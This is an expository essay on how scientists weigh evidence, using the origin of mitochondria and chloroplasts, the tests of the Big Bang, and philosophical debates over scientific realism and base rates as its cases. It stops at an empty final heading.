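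The missing DNA doesn't refute the hypothesis by itself, because all the symbiont's genes might have moved to the nucleus. Suppose there was a 30% chance of this if flagella came from bacteria. If a biologist had started with odds of 1:20 and raised them to 1:10 because flagella resemble swimming bacteria, the missing DNA would lower them to about 1:33. But genes that had moved should still resemble those of spirochaetes, much as many nuclear genes for chloroplast proteins resemble those of cyanobacteria. Martin reports that no genetic, molecular or biochemical evidence ever gave the hypothesis real support, and that everyone except Margulis has abandoned it. In the 1990s, Margulis still defended a version in which cells gained the ability to swim before they acquired mitochondria.

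Doolittle told Gitschier that there never was any evidence for the spirochaetes. This seems slightly unfair, since the resemblance to swimming bacteria was at least weak evidence. But selection could have produced the resemblance independently, as it did the wings of bats and birds, so it did little to favour the hypothesis over its rival.

Even the successful part of Sagan's theory was wrong in some details. Her diagram showed about 20 separate captures of cyanobacteria, which would account for the variety of plastids. The current consensus is that there was a single capture, in a common ancestor of land plants, red algae and green algae. Other organisms obtained their plastids later by taking in a red or green alga that already had them. Both accounts explain about equally well why similar plastids occur in very different cells, and only genetic comparisons could show which was correct.

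### What biologists still dispute

Few biologists now doubt that mitochondria and chloroplasts descend from bacteria. They are less sure which living bacteria are the closest relatives, partly because bacteria have exchanged genes since the organelles formed. Gray adds that most of the proteins in either organelle don't seem to come from its bacterial ancestor, but an organelle can descend from a bacterium and still acquire most of its proteins from elsewhere. Sato thinks that biologists stopped examining the standard picture of chloroplast origins once they had accepted it, which is a reasonable warning about the details.

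In 2024 Tyler Coale and colleagues reported that a marine alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, contains an organelle that converts nitrogen from the air into a form the cell can use. The organelle descends from a cyanobacterium, divides in step with the alga, and takes in proteins made from the alga's genes. This finding makes the general process of endosymbiosis more credible, though it is not evidence about where mitochondria came from. It also gives biologists a much younger example to study.

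Biologists have found it harder to establish what kind of cell took in the first mitochondrion. The host now seems more likely to have been an archaeon, or a descendant of one, than the primitive cell with a nucleus that many textbooks show swallowing a bacterium. In 2017 researchers described the Asgard archaea, which appear to be more closely related to eukaryotes than other archaea are. They have genes for several proteins that biologists had previously found only in eukaryotes, possibly including some involved in engulfing other cells. But the presence of these genes doesn't show what they did in an ancestor that lived well over a billion years ago.

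Biologists also disagree about whether mitochondria came early or late in the development of complex cells. William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed an early origin in 1998. In their "hydrogen hypothesis", an archaeon that needed hydrogen lived off a bacterium that released it as waste, and eventually took the bacterium in. The extra energy the bacterium provided made a complex cell possible. Those who favour a late origin think the host was already fairly complex and could engulf its food, which would explain how the bacterium got in. Gray cites a 2016 study as evidence for this view, though he doesn't treat the question as settled. In 2025 *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level and what it might mean for human disease* dated the first eukaryotic cells to about 1.5 to 1.8 billion years ago and still called the exact details of their origin uncertain.

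Biologists disagree about whether mitochondria or the ability to engulf other cells came first, and the dispute is hard to resolve because no eukaryote that branched off before mitochondria arrived is known to survive. A referee of *Breath-giving cooperation* (2017), a review of the competing hypotheses, objected that no cell without mitochondria has ever demonstrably evolved the ability to engulf others. The reply was that this is true only if mitochondria came first, which is the point in dispute. Both sides are reasoning from living eukaryotes, all of which descend from an ancestor that already had mitochondria, including the one known eukaryote that has no trace of them. Biologists can learn what cells were like before chloroplasts by studying animals and fungi, whose ancestors never had any. They have no such comparison for mitochondria, so they have to infer the order of events from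 archaea and from the genes of cells that already have both features.

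## How the Big Bang was tested with only one universe to observe

Cosmologists have no second universe to compare with ours, but they can compare distant parts of this one. Because light takes time to travel, they see those parts as they were long ago.

### What the theory claims

Cosmologists have tested the claim that the observable universe expanded and cooled from a hot, dense early state. People often combine this with two other claims that have much less support.

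Inflation is the hypothesis that the universe grew enormously within a tiny fraction of a second, before the hot early state began. It would explain why the universe looks so similar in every direction, but that state could have existed even if inflation never happened.

The other claim is that the universe had an absolute beginning. If we use general relativity to trace the expansion backwards, we reach a moment of infinite density, but physicists don't expect the theory to hold there. The physicist George Gamow, who later developed the idea of a hot Big Bang, warned in 1946 that "one must be very careful in extrapolating" the equations to such early times. The name "Big Bang" makes the two claims easier to confuse. According to the historian Helge Kragh's *What's in a Name* (2013), the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who rejected the theory, used the phrase in 1949 for the hypothesis that all matter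 "was created in one big bang". Nobody has evidence from such a moment, and the earliest well-tested evidence comes from chemical elements that formed when the expansion was between about a second and a few minutes old.

### Many galaxies but one sky

Cosmologists can count how often two galaxies lie a given distance apart, using millions of galaxies in widely separated regions. These counts give them ordinary frequencies, though among galaxies rather than universes. To treat the regions as samples of the same thing, they have to assume that the universe is similar everywhere on large scales, which they can partly check by comparing different directions.

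Having only one universe matters more for its largest features. A faint glow of microwaves, the cosmic background radiation, reaches us from the whole sky and is very slightly warmer in some patches than in others. Theories don't predict which patches will be warm, only how strong the variations should typically be at each angular size. Cosmologists label these sizes with a number ℓ, which is larger for smaller patches. For each ℓ there are 2ℓ + 1 independent patterns to average over, so even a perfect measurement leaves a fractional uncertainty of about

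√(2 / (2ℓ + 1))

in the strength of the variations. For patches about a fifth of a degree across, ℓ is around 1,000 and the uncertainty is about 3%. For the broadest variations that cosmologists use, ℓ is 2, there are only five patterns, and the uncertainty is 63%. Cosmologists call this limit cosmic variance. The variations at ℓ = 2 are weaker than the standard theory predicts, but this may be chance, and a better telescope couldn't settle the matter because there is no more sky to look at.

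This limit doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether the universe was once hot, since a hot early state would have left traces everywhere.

### A rival theory that ruled out change

In 1948 Hoyle, and separately Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, proposed the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning or end and always looks the same on a large scale. Kragh explains in *Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models* (2012) that they accepted the expansion of the universe, so they had to suppose that new matter continually appears throughout space, keeping the density constant.

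The Big Bang and steady-state theories both included expansion, so observing it couldn't decide between them. At first the measured rate of expansion counted against the Big Bang. This rate is given by the Hubble constant, the speed at which galaxies recede per unit of distance. According to Peebles (2013), in *Discovery of the Hot Big Bang*, one value in use in 1948 was 560 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years), roughly eight times the modern figure. This implied that the universe was less than two billion years old, and Hoyle objected in 1950 that our galaxy was older than that. Gamow replied in 1954 that the average galaxy in a steady-state universe would be only about 600 million years old, a third of the inverse of the Hubble constant. Our galaxy would then be far older than average, although it looks much like its neighbours. Both objections relied on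 the same mistaken value of the Hubble constant, which neither side had questioned.

The steady-state theory was easier to test in another respect, because it didn't allow the universe to have looked different in the past. The Cambridge astronomer Martin Ryle tested this by counting radio sources. Suppose that equally powerful sources are spread evenly through ordinary space. The number within a distance r grows as r³, while their brightness falls as 1/r², so the number brighter than S is

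N(>S) ∝ S^(−3/2)

If radio sources were spread evenly through static space, counting down to sources a tenth as bright should give about 32 times as many. In an expanding steady-state universe, the increase should be smaller. In 1955 Ryle reported that the count rose roughly as the inverse cube of brightness, which would mean 1,000 times as many, and he argued that this ruled out the steady-state theory.

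The Australian astronomer Bernard Mills disagreed, and *Bernard Yarnton Mills 1920-2011* (2013) concludes that he was right to distrust the counts. Ryle's instrument often blended several weak sources into one apparently stronger source. The counts were not a severe test, because they could have shown a large excess even if the steady-state theory had been true. But Ryle's colleague Peter Scheuer had analysed the fluctuations in the signal without picking out individual sources, and he found a smaller excess that turned out to be real.

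*The Cavendish Computors* (2022) recounts that in 1961 Ryle's group presented better data, which they said appeared "to provide conclusive evidence against the steady state model". A group in Sydney confirmed the result. *Star formation across cosmic time with radio surveys* (2018) gives the final value of the exponent as −1.8, which means about 63 times as many sources at a tenth of the brightness.

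The Big Bang theory had not predicted this figure either, since it too implied a less than 32-fold increase if the sources were evenly spread. But unlike the steady-state theory, it allowed radio sources to have been more common in the past. The counts were therefore good evidence that the universe has changed, but weak evidence that it began hot.

### Helium, deuterium and lithium

The light elements provide evidence about the heat. In *Understanding Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* (2021), the cosmologist Michael Turner explains how they formed. In the first second, protons and neutrons rapidly turned into one another. As the universe cooled, protons became more common, until the reactions were too slow to keep up with the expansion and left about one neutron for every seven protons.

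Nearly all neutrons ended up in helium nuclei, each of which contains two neutrons and two protons. A group of two neutrons and 14 protons therefore produces one helium nucleus and leaves 12 protons, which are hydrogen nuclei. Four of the 16 particles are in helium, so helium should make up about 25% of ordinary matter by mass.

Stars also make helium, but far less than astronomers observe. In *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014), Kragh says that the first reliable estimate of the amount of helium, in the early 1960s, was about 30%, which the steady-state theory couldn't account for. In 1964 Hoyle, an opponent of the Big Bang theory, worked with Roger Tayler to calculate that a hot Big Bang would produce about 36% helium. Michael Turner thinks an error he can't identify made this figure too high, and that Hoyle regarded such calculations as a way to refute the Big Bang. The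 amount of helium is one of the theory's most successful predictions, and all later calculations of it build on one that Hoyle, Robert Wagoner and William Fowler published in 1967.

The amounts of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and lithium depend more strongly on the density of ordinary matter. Cosmologists can now measure this density from the pattern of warm and cool patches in the background radiation, and use it to calculate what the early nuclear reactions should have produced. The figures below are approximate.

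| Element | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Helium, share of ordinary matter by mass | 25% | 24–25% |
| Deuterium atoms per million hydrogen atoms | 25 | 25 |
| Lithium atoms per 10 billion hydrogen atoms | 5 | 1.6 |

Cosmologists can also calculate the density of matter from the measured deuterium. In their units, Turner gives 0.02166 from deuterium and 0.02237 from the background radiation, each with an error of 0.00015. The two values differ by about 3%, more than three times their combined error, although Turner describes them as agreeing to better than 1%. In 2020 physicists at an underground laboratory in Italy remeasured a reaction that destroys deuterium, and most calculations with the new rate bring the two densities closer. Even a 3% difference is small, considering that one figure comes from nuclear reactions in the universe's first few minutes and the other from light released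 about 400,000 years later.

The lithium prediction fails, because very old stars contain only about a third of the expected amount. Stars can destroy lithium, which may explain the shortfall, but old stars of different temperatures contain such similar amounts that they would all have had to destroy nearly the same share. The particle physics that the calculation assumes could also be wrong. It would be surprising if the assumption of a hot early state were wrong, because the same calculation correctly predicts the amounts of helium and deuterium, even though deuterium is about 10,000 times rarer than helium by mass.

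### Radiation left over from the heat

Gamow thought the early universe was hot because in a cold, dense universe, neutrons and protons would have combined so readily that no hydrogen would remain. In 1948 he proposed that intense radiation had kept breaking up deuterium, the first step towards heavier elements, until the temperature fell to about a billion kelvins (degrees above absolute zero).

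The radiation should still fill space, although expansion would have cooled it. When distances double, the radiation's temperature halves and the number of particles in each cubic centimetre falls to an eighth. So

T_now = T_then × (n_now / n_then)^(1/3)

where n is the number of particles of ordinary matter per cubic centimetre. Gamow's rough estimate was 10^18 particles at a billion kelvins. Physicists then put the present density at about 6 × 10^(−7). The ratio is 6 × 10^(−25), its cube root is about 8 × 10^(−9), and the present temperature comes to about 8 K.

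Gamow published no such figure in these papers, but later in 1948 his colleagues Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman gave the present temperature as "about 5° K". They were lucky to come so close. Peebles finds that the density printed in their paper would give 19 K, and that they must have used a different one. They also wrongly assumed that all the elements had formed in the early universe by capturing neutrons. But because the temperature depends on the cube root of the density, a density wrong by a factor of 1,000 changes the temperature only tenfold. Even a rough calculation could therefore show that the radiation should be very cold.

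In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories in New Jersey reported unexplained noise in a radio antenna, equivalent to radiation at about 3.5 K. A Princeton group that had been preparing to look for such radiation explained what it might be. Penzias and Wilson had not been looking for it, and according to *The Rise of Big Bang Models, from Myth to Theory and Observations* (2007), they believed in continuous creation at the time.

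Penzias and Wilson had measured the radiation at only one wavelength, which couldn't show whether it was thermal, because any signal at a single wavelength can be described by a temperature. Radiation from hot, dense matter has a particular mix of wavelengths, called a thermal spectrum, and it stays thermal as the universe expands. In the early 1990s the COBE satellite measured the spectrum at many wavelengths and found that it matched a single temperature, about 2.725 K, to within roughly one part in 10,000. Starlight wouldn't match a single temperature, because it comes from stars of different temperatures at different distances.

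Kragh writes that the background radiation "killed an already dying theory", but Hoyle didn't give up. In 1993 he, Geoffrey Burbidge and Jayant Narlikar proposed a quasi-steady-state theory, in which matter appears in bursts and the universe alternately expands and contracts over very long cycles. They suggested that tiny iron needles in space absorb starlight and emit it again as microwaves.

One argument for this was that if stars had made all the helium we observe, and needles had turned all the energy released into thermal radiation, that radiation would now have a temperature of about 3 K, close to the measured value. The match is only limited support for the theory, because temperature depends on the fourth root of the energy, so even a tenfold error in the energy would change the temperature by a factor of only 1.8. The needles would also have to absorb enough light to produce an almost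 perfect thermal spectrum while letting through radio waves from distant galaxies. Few cosmologists accepted the theory.

### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

Alpher and Herman published their estimate 17 years before Penzias and Wilson's discovery, and Hoyle and his colleagues proposed the iron needles long after it. Many people would say the radiation therefore supports the Big Bang more strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this view predictivism. It holds that evidence supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if someone fitted the theory to it afterwards, which philosophers call accommodation. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) counts Leibniz, Whewell, Peirce and Popper among predictivism's defenders.

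Patrick Maher gave an example with coins. Suppose Ann predicts the results of 100 tosses and gets the first 99 right. Ben watches those 99 tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess about the last. Both predict heads for the last toss. We should trust Ann much more. Ben's 99 results give us no reason to trust his guess, because he copied them, but Ann's chance of guessing them all correctly was about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Even if we had started with odds of a trillion to one against her having some way of knowing the results, we should now be almost sure that she has one.

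Other philosophers deny that the timing matters in itself. The probability of the evidence given a theory is the same whether someone thought of the theory before or after seeing the evidence. If two physicists independently arrive at the same theory, one before an experiment and one after it, the theory can't be both well and poorly supported.

John Worrall defends a view of this kind in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* and argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of events matters. On Worrall's account, what matters is whether scientists used a fact to construct the theory, for instance to set an adjustable quantity. Ben used all 99 results to make his list. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternate between heads and tails. We would then trust Ben's prediction about as much as Ann's, even though he still made his list after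 seeing the results.

Peter Lipton offered a more practical defence of prediction. A scientist who knows the result may adjust a theory to fit it, perhaps without realizing, by choosing convenient assumptions. Nobody can do this with a result that doesn't exist yet. If we could see every choice that went into a theory, we could check for such adjustments directly, and we would learn nothing more from knowing whether the theory or the result came first. Since we usually can't, a successful prediction is a useful sign that nobody adjusted the theory to fit the result.

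The history of the background radiation supports Worrall's view. In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar reported that molecules of carbon and nitrogen in interstellar space had a temperature of 2.3 K. Astronomers later realized that the background radiation was warming them, so McKellar had in effect measured it seven years before Alpher and Herman's prediction. In 1950 Hoyle objected that Gamow's theory implied a much higher temperature than McKellar's figure. Because Alpher and Herman didn't use that figure, it would be absurd to think McKellar's paper makes the radiation weaker evidence for the Big Bang, yet we would have to think so if timing mattered in itself.

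Penzias and Wilson's measurement is more trustworthy because they made it by accident and had no interest in the prediction. An experimenter who hopes to find 5 K may stop looking for faults once the instrument shows about 5 K, but Penzias and Wilson wanted to get rid of the noise, so they had good reason to keep looking. The prediction's early date is valuable for a different reason, which is that it shows nobody adjusted the theory to fit the measurement.

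The exact temperature Alpher and Herman predicted counts for little, since they reached it partly by luck. The Big Bang theory gained support because it gave a reason to expect cold thermal radiation from every direction, which the original steady-state theory did not.

### What the current anomalies threaten

The standard theory in cosmology, called ΛCDM, adds cold dark matter and dark energy to the hot Big Bang. Cold dark matter (CDM) is an unseen substance that astronomers infer from its gravity. Dark energy (Λ) makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, and the theory treats it as constant over time. Cosmologists added dark energy after observations of exploding stars in 1998 showed the acceleration, so this part of the theory began as an accommodation. Several recent findings fit ΛCDM badly.

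#### The Hubble tension

Astronomers can measure the Hubble constant from the distances and speeds of fairly nearby galaxies. They can also infer it from the background radiation if they assume ΛCDM. The two methods give different results. SciTechDaily's *The Universe Is Expanding Too Fast and Scientists Can’t Explain Why* (2026) gives 73.50 ± 0.81 kilometres per second per megaparsec for the best local measurement and about 67.2 from the background radiation. The gap is nearly eight times the error of the local measurement.

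A single mistake in the local distances is now an unlikely explanation. The local figure combines several methods that use different kinds of stars and galaxies. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Our local universe’s expansion rate doesn’t add up, astronomers find*, the figure usually changes only slightly when the researchers leave out any one method. Several separate errors could still be pushing the figure in the same direction, or ΛCDM may be wrong about what the universe contains.

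If the higher value for the expansion rate is correct and nothing else in the theory changes, the universe is about 12.6 billion years old instead of 13.8 billion. That would be an important correction, but the universe is expanding under either value, and the disagreement gives no reason to doubt that it was once hot and dense.

#### Is dark energy changing?

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to trace how the universe has expanded. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and astronomers use this distance as a ruler. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and often suppose that

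w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. In ΛCDM, w₀ is −1 and w_a is 0. When DESI's researchers combined their data with the background radiation and exploding stars, they found a better fit if dark energy has been weakening.

The strength of the evidence that dark energy changes depends on which stars astronomers include. With one catalogue it was 4.2 sigma, which means that if dark energy were constant, chance would produce a departure this large about once in 37,000 times. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports that after astronomers recalibrated the brightness of the stars, the result fell to 3.2 sigma, or about once in 700. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for how dark energy might change and three sets of stars, and got results from 2.1 to 3.7 sigma.

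DESI's researchers have also run the same test on successive releases of overlapping data, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) uses a score that would reach 20 at most one time in 20 if dark energy were constant. The score for the second release alone reaches 20, but the average score for the first two releases is 17.51.

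Cosmologists still disagreed in November 2026. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" by the result, and George Efstathiou, who isn't. Efstathiou notes that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because the 1 in 50,000 is a likelihood, calculated on the assumption that dark energy is constant and the measurements have no unknown faults. The recalibration shows how much a small correction can matter.

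The same month, the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project that used a telescope in Chile, released its final results. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) says they "don't quite fit the leading theory". DESI had completed its planned map of 47 million galaxies and quasars in April, according to Innovate UK's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. The Greek newspaper Τα Νέα reported in *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026) that the first papers using all the data should appear by 2027.

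If dark energy is weakening, ΛCDM is wrong and forecasts of the distant future will have to change, but the account of the early universe would barely change. When distances were a tenth of what they are now, matter was 1,000 times as dense, so dark energy had little influence even if it was somewhat stronger or weaker than today.

#### Early galaxies

Since 2022 the James Webb Space Telescope has found more bright galaxies in the early universe than most models predicted. Astronomers have confirmed that some of them existed less than 300 million years after the Big Bang. A few early reports of enormous galaxies were probably mistaken, because growing black holes can produce light that looks like starlight. To explain the rest, astronomers have suggested that early galaxies turned gas into stars more efficiently, formed stars in short bursts or contained less dust.

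These galaxies mainly cast doubt on models of how stars form. If the explanations fail, the galaxies could also cast doubt on ΛCDM's account of how quickly dark matter clumped. They do not support the steady-state theory, which implies that distant galaxies should resemble nearby ones, because the earliest galaxies Webb has found are mostly small and contain few heavy elements.

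## Base rates for theories and alternatives nobody has thought of

Cosmologists can't count other universes, but we might be able to estimate how likely the Big Bang theory is to be true from the track record of other theories. If nine in ten theories with as much evidence had turned out to be true, we could start from that frequency. Philosophers have looked for such a figure in the history of science and reached opposite conclusions.

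### Successful theories that were false

Scientific realists hold that well-confirmed theories are typically at least approximately true. Their main argument is that the theories' success would otherwise be an incredible coincidence. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles, predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion, which would be very strange if nothing like an electron existed. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers call this the no-miracles argument.

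Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of twelve theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as we can tell, refer to nothing real. The list includes the theories of phlogiston (a substance chemists thought burning materials gave off), caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms we still accept, there were half a dozen whose terms we don't. Inferring from such failures that today's theories are probably false is called the pessimistic induction.

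The ether is Laudan's best case against realism. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in the ether implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This surprising prediction proved correct. Realists can reply that the prediction depends only on how waves combine, which is the part of the theory that has survived. Laudan objects that if tests support only some parts of a theory, they may not support its deepest claims. He seems to be right, and realists who give this reply should also be less confident of the deepest claims in current theories.

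### The missing base rate

In 2000 Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument leaves out a base rate, the same error a doctor makes by forgetting how rare a disease is. Magnus and Callender's *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004) argues that the pessimistic induction has the same flaw.

Suppose that true theories always succeed and false ones succeed only 5% of the time. If 10 theories in 1,000 are true, those 10 will succeed, but so will about 50 of the 990 false ones, so a successful theory has only about a 17% chance of being true. If 300 in 1,000 are true, they will succeed along with 35 of the 700 false ones, so a successful theory has about a 90% chance of being true, even though success is equally good evidence in both cases.

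A base rate is easy to assume without noticing. In an example from Magnus and Callender, a theory has a 90% chance of success overall, a true theory has a 95% chance, and a false theory has a 5% chance. A successful theory is then 99.7% likely to be true. But the 90% figure is consistent with the other two only if about 94% of all theories, successful or not, are true.

Laudan's guess implies that about one successful past theory in seven was true, but it doesn't tell us how often false theories succeed. Success could still be good evidence of truth. If true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5% of the time, we would get Laudan's ratio if about one past theory in 120 was true. Perhaps scientists propose true theories more often now because they know more. If the share has risen to 30%, with the same success rates, today's successful theories are about 90% likely to be true. An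 anti-realist will deny that the share has risen, and neither side has measured it.

### Why nobody can settle it by counting

Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could count theories to find a base rate. Nobody can list all the theories that scientists considered and dropped. Someone could instead count just the adopted theories, but scientists adopted them largely because they were successful, so the sample would contain few unsuccessful theories whether or not success is related to truth.

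It is also unclear what counts as one theory. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, since it changed over time and varied between physicists. Laudan lists the electromagnetic ether and the optical ether separately, but someone else could count them as one theory or as a dozen. Limiting the count to fundamental theories doesn't help much, because scientists' views about which theories are fundamental have also changed.

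Estimates of how often past theories succeeded vary greatly with which theories are counted. A student essay published by Philsoc (2021), an Oxford philosophical society, describes two attempts to show that Laudan's examples are unrepresentative. Ludwig Fahrbach argued that the theory changes on Laudan's list all happened during the first 5% of all scientific work ever done. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 past theories at random from a collection he had compiled, and classified 29 (about 73%) as accepted, six as abandoned and five as still debated. Laudan's guess implies a rate of one in seven. But "accepted" means only that scientists still believe the theory, and anti-realists doubt that scientists are right to believe it.

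A larger sample would have the same problem. People with the disease eventually develop symptoms, so doctors can find out how many of those who tested positive were ill, but no comparable sign later shows which theories are true. Magnus and Callender therefore argue that if realists have some other way of knowing how many current theories are true, they don't need the no-miracles argument. Without one, they have to assume what the anti-realist denies.

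### Attempts to rescue the no-miracles argument

Some defenders of the no-miracles argument deny that it commits the base rate fallacy. Michael Devitt's *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists are defending only "well-established" theories, not current theories in general. This fairly describes what most realists believe, but they still need a reason to think that most well-established theories are true. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues instead that people can neglect a base rate only if they have access to it. That may clear realists of the fallacy, but it doesn't show that the theories they defend are true.

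Other realists say that the argument is an inference to the best explanation and has nothing to do with probabilities. Howson replied in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (2013) that the argument has a natural probabilistic form. Without probabilities, it is also hard to say how confident a realist should be.

Howson's comparison with a disease assumes that a theory is like a patient picked at random. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that this assumption is wrong because scientists don't pick theories at random. As Nyström explains in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (2025), Henderson takes the high success rate of science as evidence that scientists' methods of selection favour true theories. Boge and Dyck reply that this still puts no lower limit on the probability that a particular theory is true. They seem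 to be right. If one candidate in a million is true and scientists' methods make true theories 100 times as common among accepted theories as among candidates, only one accepted theory in 10,000 is true.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann made a more promising proposal in 2018. They try to get the base rate from the share of tested theories in a research field that succeed. Let S mean that a theory succeeds and T that it is approximately true. Since a successful theory is either true or false,

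P(S) = P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not-T) × P(not-T)

Solving for the base rate gives

P(T) = [P(S) − P(S | not-T)] / [P(S | T) − P(S | not-T)]

The table assumes, as before, that true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5% of the time.

| Share of tested theories that succeed | Share that must be true | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 53% |
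| 20% | 16% | 79% |
| 50% | 47% | 95% |

Even a field in which most theories fail can therefore support realism, if its theories succeed more often than false ones would by luck. A single success is much less informative, because when many theories are tested, at least one false theory is likely to succeed by luck.

Boge asks why the success of older theories should tell us anything about a new one. The successes of Newton's theory gave no assurance that general relativity would be right where the two theories differ. Nyström answers that if we know nothing about a theory except its field, we should treat it as a typical member of that field. But physicists nearly always know more than that, so they have to decide which earlier theories the new one resembles, which is the reference class problem again.

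Boge also objects that many theories in a field contradict one another. If a field has produced ten theories of which at most one can be true, and five have succeeded, at least four of the nine false ones succeeded. Nyström accepts the arithmetic, but says that it counts against the assumption that false theories rarely succeed, not against the method of estimating success rates. He is right that Dawid and Hartmann's argument is valid, but its conclusion is very sensitive to that assumption. If false theories succeed 15% of the time instead of 5%, then in a field where 20% of theories succeed, a successful theory has only a 29% chance of being true.

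### Theories missing from the list

The chance that a false theory succeeds is hard to estimate because it covers every false theory, including those nobody has thought of. Scientists have the same difficulty when they compare a few particular theories. If H₁ and H₂ are the only theories anyone has proposed, and C is the catch-all hypothesis that neither is true, the probability of the evidence is

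P(E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) + P(E | C) × P(C)

Nobody can calculate P(E | C), because no definite predictions follow from the catch-all, C. Suppose a physicist gives H₁ and H₂ credences of 45% each and leaves 10% for C. The evidence has a probability of 50% under H₁ and 0.5% under H₂, so it favours H₁ over H₂ by 100 to 1. If the evidence would be impossible under C, her credence in H₁ should rise to 99%. If it would be certain under C, her credence in H₁ should rise only to 69%. She can't find out which figure is nearer the truth by comparing H₁ with H₂ more carefully.

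Van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" objection raises a similar problem. Scientists who believe their best explanation must also think that the true one is probably among those they have considered. He added that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence at least as well, and most of them must be false because they contradict one another. If all we know about our best theory is that it is one of the many that explain the evidence this well, we should consider it very improbable.

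The first part of this argument is strong. The second part assumes that the theory is a random member of the group, an assumption Henderson rejects for the no-miracles argument. Peter Lipton replied that scientists need largely true background beliefs to rank theories reliably, and that they reached those beliefs by ranking earlier theories, so the truth must sometimes have been among the theories they ranked. This is a good answer to someone who grants that scientists rank theories reliably, but the anti-realist doesn't have to.

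Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternative theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collected in the reproductive organs and passed to the offspring. On Stanford's account, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might be alike because the same inherited material shaped both. Stanford sees no reason to think that today's scientists are better at thinking of alternatives.

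Anjan Chakravartty has called this new argument a red herring. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, disagrees because the argument explains why science falls short when it does, whereas the pessimistic induction only generalizes from past failures. An explanation also helps us judge where the problem is likely to be serious. Darwin had little idea what kind of thing could carry inheritance, so he was in a poor position to list the possibilities. A geneticist who asks which of two species is more closely related to a third is in a much better position. Stanford's examples are therefore a reason for much more caution about some theories than about others, and they don't give a general rate at which scientists miss the truth.

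### When nobody can find an alternative

Scientists sometimes count a lack of alternatives in a theory's favour. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that this can be reasonable even before anyone has tested the theory. Dawid was particularly interested in string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and which physicists have not been able to test directly.

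An alternative here means a different theory that also fits the existing data and meets the field's other requirements. The argument uses a failed search as evidence about how many alternatives exist. It has several conditions:

- The more alternatives there are, the less likely it is that the theory's predictions are all correct, and the less likely it is that a search finds nothing.
- A search is more likely to fail if the problem is harder.
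- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is.
- The failed search bears on the theory only through what it shows about the number of alternatives.
- The person isn't already certain how many alternatives there are, or certain that there are infinitely many.

Given these conditions, a failed search for alternatives raises the theory's probability. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that her theory has no alternatives and an 80% chance that it has nine. She assumes that exactly one acceptable theory is correct and considers them all equally probable, so her credence in her own is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. Suppose also that if the nine alternatives exist, a search has a 25% chance of missing them all. Finding none then raises the probability that none exist to 50%, and her credence in her theory to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%.

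But if the problem is so hard that a search would miss all nine 95% of the time, her credence rises only to 29%. The assumption that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent also matters. If hard problems tend to have more solutions, a failed search may indicate that the problem is hard and therefore that more theories remain undiscovered. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, identifies this assumption and proves a more general version of the theorem.

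Tushar Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the effect is significant only if people choose implausible priors for the number of alternatives. If the physicist had started with a 1% credence that there were no alternatives, the first search would have raised her credence in the theory only from 11% to 13%. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field. He may be right where researchers have often failed to find alternatives to a theory and then seen it pass its tests, but his reply is less convincing for a theory that goes far beyond anything they have been able to test.

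van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without observations. For example, someone who is certain that infinitely many theories fit any set of data will learn nothing from a failed search for alternatives. The argument can still be useful to people who are unsure how many alternatives there are, but it depends on that prior uncertainty and doesn't supply it.

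### How exposed different claims are

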